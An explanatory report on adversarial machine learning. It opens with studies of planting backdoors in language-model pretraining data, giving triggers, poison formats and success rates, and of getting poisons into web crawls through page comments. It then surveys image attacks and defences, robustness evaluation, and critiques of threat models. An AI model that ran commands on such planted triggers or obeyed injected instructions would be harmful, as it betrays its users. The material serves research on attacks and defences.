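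With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later training. A 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 92.7% of tasks when the trigger was a file path containing one company's name, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. The successful poisons were ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact. Poisons written as sample conversations demonstrating the behaviour worked on 3.2% of tasks, even with the file-path trigger.

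Hu and colleagues then reduced the number of poisoned documents for the rare string. In one training run, success fell from 20.0% with the full number to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, which made up 0.0005% of the text. These documents contained slightly more text in total than Souly's 250 longer ones, so an amount of poison that reliably produced gibberish hardly worked for the harder task. The test shows that 250 documents is not a general threshold for backdoors. It does not refute the claim that the number of poisons needed stays constant as the training set grows, because the training set stayed the same size and the share of poisons fell along with their number.

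An attacker must also get the poisoned documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of doing this by posting poisons as comments on web pages. About 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl had comments, 71.9% of test comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. Together, these figures give a 0.13% chance per page. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. They simulated the posting without altering live websites.

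They also trained models on comments that favoured one brand over another. After fine-tuning, larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. The two studies planted different behaviours and used different training, so neither trend can be assumed to hold for the much larger models that companies sell.

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), using a small MNIST classifier much like the one in BadNets. They stamped a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training set also contained clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified only 9.8% of patched images of these four digits as "7". Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised the figure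 to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

Their proposed explanation also applies to the three-pixel cat. Without clean 0s to 4s, the network can learn to predict the label "7" from the shape of the digit, the patch or both. Clean copies of the same digits have their true labels, so the shape can't account for the "7" and only the patch can. The effect also appeared in language models. One model was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples meant to make it answer in German when a prompt contained the name Michael, but it never did so. With 100,000 similar clean examples added, it did so 72% of the time. A defender who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on that batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong with it. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models and fine-tuning, so it is not known whether the same happens in pretraining.

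## How gradient attacks became the test for defences

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training networks on adversarial examples in 2013, but their slow attack made this expensive. With the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), Goodfellow and colleagues could replace the ordinary loss with the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for an altered copy:

$$\tilde L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

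The training program computes a new altered copy at every step, so the attack is always based on the network's current weights. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits. When the trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

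### Why the first adversarial training failed

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet. Their networks resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Some networks did better on single-step adversarial examples than on ordinary images, because the attack used the correct label to compute the perturbation and the networks had learned to recognise the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking.

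A network trained on single-step adversarial examples can lower its training loss in two ways. It can become robust, or it can change the shape of the loss around each image so that a single gradient step no longer finds a harmful perturbation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that the second had happened. On an ordinary Inception v3 network, a single-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack achieved, but on one trained on single-step examples it achieved only 7%. The loss curved so sharply that the slope at the original image was a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. It had not flattened, because the adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's.

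A black-box attack could therefore succeed more often than a white-box one. With changes limited to 16 brightness levels, the trained network misclassified 26.6% of single-step examples built on its own gradient and 36.3% of those built on an undefended Inception v4 network. Goodfellow's MNIST network had shown a smaller effect of the same kind, misclassifying 17.9% of examples built on itself and 19.6% of those built on an undefended network.

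Tramèr and colleagues proposed also training a network on images perturbed to fool other, fixed networks, because its training cannot weaken those perturbations. One of their networks won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defences. But Mądry and colleagues pointed out that projected gradient descent (PGD) still reliably fooled such networks when the attacker had their weights.

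### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, tried to shrink the gradients themselves. They used a softmax function with an extra constant $T$, the temperature:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 give probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00 at a temperature of 1, but 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32 at a temperature of 100. Defensive distillation has four steps:

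1. Train a network at a high temperature.
2. Use it to compute class probabilities for every training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues hoped that the probabilities would teach the second network how classes resemble one another and so make it smoother. They tested this network with a targeted attack that makes large changes to at most 112 pixel values. At a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average size of the gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation.

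Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that these tiny gradients were an artefact of the temperature. During training, the softmax function divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times as large. After training, the temperature goes back to 1 but the scores stay large, so the softmax outputs are almost exactly 0 or 1.

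The two-pixel cat from the start of this report shows the effect. Multiplying its classifier's weights by 100 gives (200, −300), and the score of the picture (0.7, 0.3) rises from 0.5 to 50. The slope of the loss with respect to the score shrinks from −0.378 to about $-2 \times 10^{-22}$. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of "cat" rounds to 1 and the slope to 0, so FGSM leaves the picture unchanged. But the boundary between cat and dog has not moved, and the earlier shift of 0.15 per pixel still changes the answer to "dog". Vanishing gradients had stalled the attack on neural networks in 2013 in much the same way.

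Carlini and Wagner made three small changes to a standard attack, including reducing the scores that go into the softmax function. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A month later, in August 2016, Carlini and Wagner published a stronger attack that avoids the softmax function altogether. To get an image $x$ classified as a chosen class $t$, it solves

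$$\min_\delta \; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the score for class $i$ before the softmax function. The inner difference is the lead that the best other class has over the target. It is positive until the attack succeeds. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the target must pull ahead, so a higher value produces adversarial examples that the network misclassifies more confidently. For the cat with the enlarged weights, the lead of "cat" over "dog" is 50, and its gradient is (200, −300). This has the same direction as before distillation and is far from zero.

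The constant $c$ balances the size of the perturbation against the need to change the classifier's answer. The attack fails if $c$ is too small and changes the image more than necessary if $c$ is too large, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest value that works. No single value works well with the ordinary loss, because the slope of that loss averaged about one millionth around the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough for the attack to make progress at the start would later outweigh the term that keeps the perturbation small.

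The attack also has to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can upset optimisers that remember their earlier steps. Including the clipping in the objective creates flat regions where the optimiser gets stuck. Carlini and Wagner instead replaced each pixel with a new variable $w_i$:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays in range whatever value $w_i$ takes, so the attacker can use any standard optimiser.

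L0 and L-infinity limits needed separate versions of the attack. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each successful run, it freezes the pixel whose change contributed least, and it stops when a run fails. The L-infinity version penalises every change above a threshold, which it gradually lowers, because penalising only the largest change makes the optimiser swing back and forth between pixels.

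The table gives the average perturbation needed to produce a randomly chosen wrong class. Every attack in it succeeded on 100% of images.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 16 pixels | 19 pixels |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 13 pixels | 15 pixels |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 |

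Distillation nearly doubled two of the CIFAR-10 figures, but a change of 0.023 is still less than 6 of the 255 brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the size of the perturbation the new attack needed was unrelated to temperature.

They broke the defence a second time without using its gradients. They built high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and tested them on a distilled one. With $\kappa = 40$, practically all of them transferred. Dividing the scores by the temperature repaired the attack that Szegedy's group had used but not FGSM, and this difference remained unexplained.

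Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to test any new defence against a strong attack and to check that high-confidence adversarial examples made for an undefended network do not also fool the defended one.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves an attacker without useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for it in all nine defences at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on it. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each original paper had set for attackers.

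Athalye and colleagues distinguished three forms of what they called obfuscated gradients. One form, shattered gradients, consists of gradients that are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Suppose the two-pixel classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.05. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never changes the score, so the true gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The attacker can run the picture through the rounding step as usual but leave that step out when computing the gradient. This gives the same gradient as before, (−0.76, 1.13), and leads to the picture (0.55, 0.45), which rounding does not change and the classifier classifies as a dog. Athalye and colleagues named this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works because a defence that cleans up an image returns something close to the original, so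 its derivative is roughly that of a function that returns its input unchanged. For other steps, the attacker computes the gradient using a smooth function that approximates the step.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the image or the network at random, so a single gradient reflects only one random outcome. Attackers get around this by averaging the gradient over many outcomes. This method, called expectation over transformation, was also used to make the printed turtle.

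Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a long calculation on the image before classifying it, such as a search for the most similar image a generative model can produce. Backpropagation through so many steps makes the gradients too small or too large to use. The attacker can sometimes write the image as a function of other variables, using a function whose outputs the defence's calculation leaves unchanged, and optimise those variables instead. BPDA can also bypass the calculation.

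| Defence | What it does to the image | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses it or rebuilds it from clean pieces, among other methods | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Changes its size and adds a border at random | 32.8% | 0% |
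| PixelDefend | Moves it towards more probable images | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding was meant to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. They broke random resizing by averaging over a sample of its random patterns, although its designers had considered an attack over many patterns computationally impossible. Defense-GAN was the one defence they broke only partly, and their attack on it succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST.

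They listed several signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, as with Tramèr's ImageNet networks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not succeed every time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

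A defence that shows none of these signs may still be weak. Athalye and colleagues therefore argued that researchers must try an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Because an attacker needs only one successful method, the defender has to show that none exists.

### Attacks that fail for technical reasons

According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), researchers later found that the robustness of 13 defences had again been overestimated, even though these defences were published after a set of evaluation guidelines. The paper proposes automatic checks for six ways in which a gradient attack can fail even though adversarial examples exist.

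| What goes wrong | How to notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable derivative | The gradient is zero or the calculation returns an error | Use BPDA |
| Randomness makes the gradient unreliable | The loss varies by 10% or more on average over 100 tiny random changes | Average over the randomness |
| The program throws away a success | An earlier image fooled the model but the final one does not | Return the best image found |
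| The attack stops too early | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools the simplified model under attack but not the full one | Attack the complete defence |
| The attack gets stuck in a flat region | It fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe two of the failures in the table, the discarded successes and the last one listed. Four widely used software libraries had versions of PGD that returned the final image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. Attacks were also stopped too early often enough to affect published results. Two defences had been tested with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Removing the limit on changes to the image works as a check because the attacker could then turn it into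 a real picture of another class. If the attack still fails, the attack itself must be at fault.

The checks for missing and unreliable gradients come before the attack and need only a small sample of images. The other checks come after the attack, which the researcher then repeats on the affected images. The last two remedies are hard to automate because they require someone to understand the defence. Pintor and colleagues compare the checks to software testing, which can find known faults but cannot prove that none remain.

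### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The two defences in Athalye's study that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. The stronger one came from Mądry and colleagues, who described training as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner problem is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation of each image that raises the network's loss the most. The outer problem is ordinary training on the perturbed images. If the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause is small for an image, no attack within those limits can do much harm, whatever method the attacker uses. Adversarial training with FGSM fits the same formula, but FGSM's single step often falls well short of the worst perturbation, and the network learns to make that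 step even less effective.

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner problem. For each batch of images, they ran the attack, computed the weight gradient on the altered images, and updated the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training. On CIFAR-10, they took seven attack steps per update, so each update required about eight gradient computations instead of one.

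The network also had to be large, because separating whole regions around the images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. Small networks that could learn to classify ordinary images sometimes returned the same class for every image when trained with PGD. Larger networks trained with FGSM at the same high limits were not robust to PGD.

The large CIFAR-10 network, which had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. The same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 8 percentage points. The protection also depended on the type and size of perturbation used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the perturbation exceeded the training limit of 0.3. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the reported results, but noted that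 training only on L-infinity examples gives limited protection under other measures of distance.

### Upper bounds and certificates

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. If the best known attack fools a classifier on 55 of 100 test images, the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 45%, and a better attack may lower that figure. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the limit changes the classifier's answer for a given image. If a method certifies the correct answer for 30 of the 100 images, robust accuracy is at least 30%, so the true figure is between 30% and 45%.

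For the two-pixel cat, changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by at most $\varepsilon \times (2 + 3)$. Because the score is 0.5, this proves that no change of less than 0.1 per pixel can alter the answer. The attack with a shift of 0.15 succeeds, so the smallest change that alters the answer is at most 0.15 per pixel. Brightening both pixels by 0.15 leaves the answer unchanged, but this does not prove that every other change of that size would too. Deep networks have no such simple formula, because the effect of each pixel depends on the others.

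Randomised smoothing avoids having to analyse the network. For a classifier $f$, it defines a new classifier that returns the class $f$ gives most often when the image contains random Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \quad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A small perturbation of $x$ shifts the distribution of noisy images only slightly, so it can only slightly change how often the classifier returns each class. If the most common class has probability $p$ of at least one half, it remains the most common under every perturbation with an L2 size below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, this radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The defender estimates $p$ by classifying many noisy copies, so the guarantee can be wrong, with a small probability that the defender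 chooses.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee for this method and certified 49% of ImageNet pictures against perturbations with an L2 size below 0.5. No other kind of certified defence had been feasible on ImageNet. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture, a perturbation of size 0.5 changes each value by only about a third of one brightness level. An L-infinity limit of 4 levels allows an L2 size of up to 6.1, about twelve times as much. The guarantee also differs from patch certificates, which cover any change within a small region.

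A certificate can also hold for a wrong answer. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* describes attacks on smoothed classifiers, where an attack's strength is the radius within which the classifier is certified to keep returning the wrong class.

How much the attacker may change the image also matters. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the task is trivial if the altered image may be far from the original, and that no attack exists if it must stay too close.

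### Robust accuracy in 2026

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard attack that needs no tuning. It combines four methods. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, a third, FAB, searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail to fool the model. Combining them helps because some defences defeat one or more of the methods, but in the tests at least one always worked well. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so it does not replace an attack designed for a particular defence.

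A defence will also look more robust than it is if it is tested with a faulty implementation of an attack. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Only a few outperformed the rest, and programming faults kept many from finding better adversarial examples or from running at all. New attacks had often looked better than older ones because their designers tested them with different settings or more computation.

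*RobustBench* (2020) describes a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, a large convolutional network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack with a limit of 8 brightness levels. Mądry's network reached 45.8% at the same limit in 2017, under a weaker test. Progress has been substantial, but the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack, even though they are small pictures in ten simple classes. None of the 98 models in its category dates from after 2024.

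Bunzel's main concern was the loss of ordinary accuracy in robust models. Papers on these models rarely compare their ordinary accuracy with that of a normally trained model. The table gives averages over all the models in each category, and its last two columns show how many percentage points of ordinary accuracy the robust models lose. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against an ordinary model of similar design |
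|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8 levels | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8 levels | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4 levels | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because it compares models with similar designs, and the best ordinary models often have better ones. About half of its comparisons use a related design instead of the same one. Counting only exact matches lowers the loss on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 to 14.0 points and leaves the ImageNet figure unchanged.

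The most robust models lose less accuracy on ordinary pictures than the average, but they are still less accurate than the best ordinary models. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models averaged 77.9% on ordinary pictures, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model. In the main CIFAR-10 category, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, came closest to the best ordinary model, scoring 4.27 points lower.

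## What the early attacks changed in research and practice, and what critics say they distorted

Research on adversarial examples has grown rapidly since 2014. Nicholas Carlini, who co-designed the Carlini–Wagner attack, kept a list of papers on the subject. His reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019, links to a list of more than 1,000 papers. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when Carlini stopped updating it in September 2025, so it grew by an average of roughly 2,000 papers a year between those dates.

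A research group at Waseda University has continued Carlini's list using a classifier trained on his entries. The group counts 2,806 papers from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026, including 226 in August 2026. The threshold for inclusion is low, at a score of 40%, and many of the papers concern chatbots or AI agents, so research on image classifiers may not have sped up.

Attacks seem to have attracted more of this work than defences, though the balance depends on which papers are counted. To build *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models can break published defences, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues searched 612,495 papers from ten years. They found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, about one in six of which might concern defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) dates the gap to around 2016 and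 finds it widest in 2021, although its sample comes from papers cited in surveys and so underrepresents recent work. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on self-driving, found that 48 of 53 papers presented new attacks and only 8 presented effective defences.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) covers more than 400 papers from six leading venues over three years. About 74% of the papers at machine-learning venues focused on defence, compared with 40% at computer-vision venues.

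### Why images dominated

Images made the research easy to do. NIST notes that image data are continuous, so researchers can apply gradient methods directly. If the gradient shows that a pixel should be slightly brighter, the attacker can change its value from 120 to 121 and still have a valid picture. Words can't be changed in such small steps, and a malicious program has to keep working after the attacker changes it.

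The datasets were free and small, and each image had one correct label. Two groups that set the same limit on changes to an image, such as 8 brightness levels per pixel, could compare their results as a single percentage. Anyone could also see that the altered panda was still a panda, whereas readers have to trust the researchers that an altered malicious PDF still does its damage. The 2021 survey found that even at machine-learning venues, most work on attacks and defences used vision models.

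Tables of data, such as bank records, received less attention. An attacker who changes one column may have to change others to keep the record plausible, and the rules for what is plausible differ between applications. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that the number of papers on these attacks rose from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off. None of the papers it reviewed had appeared in a journal on AI or machine learning.

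### Shared code and a shared vocabulary

Open-source libraries soon let researchers run attacks without programming each one themselves. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) lists three: CleverHans, managed by Papernot, Goodfellow and others; Foolbox, from the Bethge Lab; and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. CleverHans was meant for building attacks and defences and for benchmarking both. Shared code also spread mistakes, such as versions of projected gradient descent that discarded successful adversarial examples.

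Researchers from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen then tried to standardise how defences are tested. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adopted Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's outputs. Adding one fixed random vector to a network's output fails this test, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. An attack also has to stay within the limits the defence claims. If a defence claims to resist only L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack with a larger change may be useful research, but it does not break the defence.

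The terms have since entered government guidance. Apostol Vassilev, an author of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, describes it as a "foundational standard", although following it is voluntary. The 2025 edition separates predictive AI, which includes image classifiers, from generative AI. For predictive AI, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, an approach that goes back to the Berkeley taxonomy of 2006. The early attacks on images fit into it as follows:

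| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | What it violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Test inputs, or only queries in the black-box version | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Training | Training data | Availability |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Training data | Integrity |
| Clean-label poisoning | Training | Training data, but not the labels | Availability or integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training and use | Training data and test inputs | Integrity |

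By these definitions, an adversarial patch is an evasion attack. The part on generative AI has no separate section on evasion. The main attacks it covers on a finished model are direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. Both parts cover poisoning.

### Which attacker needs an invisible change?

The main criticism of this research came from within it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences studied a game with little connection to security. In that game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen test image and may change it only within a small size limit. They found these rules in well over fifty recent papers. They then looked for real situations that might justify different degrees of freedom for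 the attacker:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change that nobody can notice | No convincing example found |
| A given image with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
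| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed, so they will accept a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. A spammer can draw an image advertisement from scratch, so there is no original it has to resemble. Someone trying to get past a checkpoint with both a camera and a guard would do better with a realistic mask than with Sharif's eyeglasses, which fool only the software. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can spray the number plate with a coating that overexposes the photograph.

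Gilmer and colleagues also described the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on such images. Members of the public had similarly fooled an app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, using a dachshund in a hot dog costume, among other things.

A defence against small perturbations may offer little protection against other changes, as an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues showed. They tested Mądry's MNIST network, the best defence of its kind, which nobody had broken within its limit of 0.3 per pixel. They left each digit and its immediate surroundings unchanged but allowed any change to the background. The digits were still easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a single line across the image at a random angle, which requires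 no knowledge of the network, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

The paper includes Goodfellow's dissent from his co-authors on the test set attack. He argued that the total number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The adversarial examples produced by the fast gradient sign method take up a tiny part of the space of images, but an attacker can reach one in a single step. Whether a defence is worth the loss of ordinary accuracy therefore depends on how often attackers turn up.

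Mądry's CIFAR-10 network can illustrate the calculation. It classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly and 45.8% under attack, while the same design with ordinary training got 95.2% of ordinary images right. Suppose the undefended network gets every adversarial example wrong, and let $q$ be the share of images that come from attackers. The defended network is right more often overall if

$$0.458\,q > (0.952 - 0.873)(1 - q)$$

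which holds when $q$ is above about 15%. For another defence, the paper gives a break-even point of 7.1%. These figures treat all errors as equally costly, which they seldom are in security.

### The case for a simple test

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and the other inventors of the fast gradient sign method introduced limits on the size of image changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 they had not. The best defences trained models directly on the quantity being measured and did not seem to help against other kinds of change.

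Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, defended the toy problem the following year. They accepted that resisting small perturbations does not make a model secure against realistic attackers, but argued that a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. A precise limit on perturbations also makes a claim of robustness falsifiable, since other researchers can look for a perturbation within the limit that fools the model.

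The argument is sound when the real attacker can do everything the simulated one can. That is true of someone who uploads image files to a website, but not of someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, because the camera, the distance and the rest of the system limit what reaches the classifier. When researchers tried published patch attacks on commercial cars, most had no effect. A failed robustness test is therefore good evidence against a classifier that accepts files from strangers, but weaker evidence about a complete system that gets its images from a camera.

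Adversarial testing is also useful even when no attacker is expected. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. They also regard robustness as a measure of how much machine vision differs from human vision.

### Attackers outside the laboratory

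Practitioners have been slow to treat adversarial examples as a threat. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about them but lacked the tools to deal with them. The survey quotes a remark that the subject "looks futuristic". *Ares* attributes the slow response to unconvincing threat models as well as the lack of tools.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes "well-known cases" in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, caused stop signs to be misread as speed limit signs, and caused people wearing glasses to be misidentified "in high-security settings". These appear to be research demonstrations, such as Sharif's eyeglass tests, rather than criminal attacks.

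Real attackers exist, but the methods documented by 2018 were cruder. Gilmer and colleagues point to cropped and re-filmed videos, spam hidden in images, and viruses that encrypt their own code, none of which requires a gradient. Carlini and colleagues add that few people have a financial reason to make self-driving cars misread signs, although papers use this example most often.

Malware detection is a more plausible target, because criminals already make money by evading it. Biggio reported in the 2025 lecture that adding a few bytes of padding to a Windows program could get it past MalConv, a convolutional network that reads raw program files. Another attack copied sections of harmless programs into malicious ones, using a gradient-free search to choose the best combination. To the researchers' surprise, it also evaded some commercial antivirus products. The experiment does not show that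 criminals use this method.

### Perturbations as protection

The clearest use of these methods by ordinary people is defensive. Fawkes, a free tool released by researchers at the University of Chicago in 2020, slightly alters a person's photographs before they go online. It works much like the poisoned frogs of 2018. The altered photographs look normal, but a network extracts features from them that resemble another person's. If a company trains a face-recognition system on them, the system learns the wrong features and then fails to recognise the person in unaltered pictures.

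Shawn Shan and colleagues, who built Fawkes, reported that it protected users more than 95% of the time, and more than 80% of the time if the company also had some unaltered photographs of them. In 2021, Evani Radiya-Dixit, Florian Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that users of any such tool cannot update an altered photograph after someone has copied it. The company can then wait for a better recognition model or train one on photographs altered by the same tool, and the researchers showed that both approaches defeated the protection.

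Nightshade, which Shan's group introduced in 2023, protects artists by poisoning image generators. A poisoned picture looks to a person like it matches its caption, but a generator trained on it learns to associate the caption with something else, so a request for a dog might produce a cat. The group reported that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt the response to one prompt in the widely used generator Stable Diffusion XL. But the changes to the pictures have to survive any cleaning before training. In 2025, LightShed's developers, who built the tool to expose this weakness, reported that it detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and removed them.

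Other tools try to stop a generator from imitating an artist's style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, found that simple methods, such as enlarging the picture with standard software, could get around these tools. Artists face the same difficulty as earlier designers of defences, because they have to commit to a method before their opponent does. Research on protective uses continues, and Waseda's list of papers for August 2026 includes a survey of the subject and a new method for protecting photographs against face-swapping.

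### How much progress in twenty years?

In an October 2025 lecture, Biggio described "still small progress after 20+ years" and attributed it to the difficulty of testing defences reliably. *AutoAdvExBench* supports this explanation, counting more than thirty defences that passed peer review and later turned out to be ineffective.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues largely agree in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025). They consider even the toy problem of small perturbations mostly unsolved, and current robustness scores support this view.

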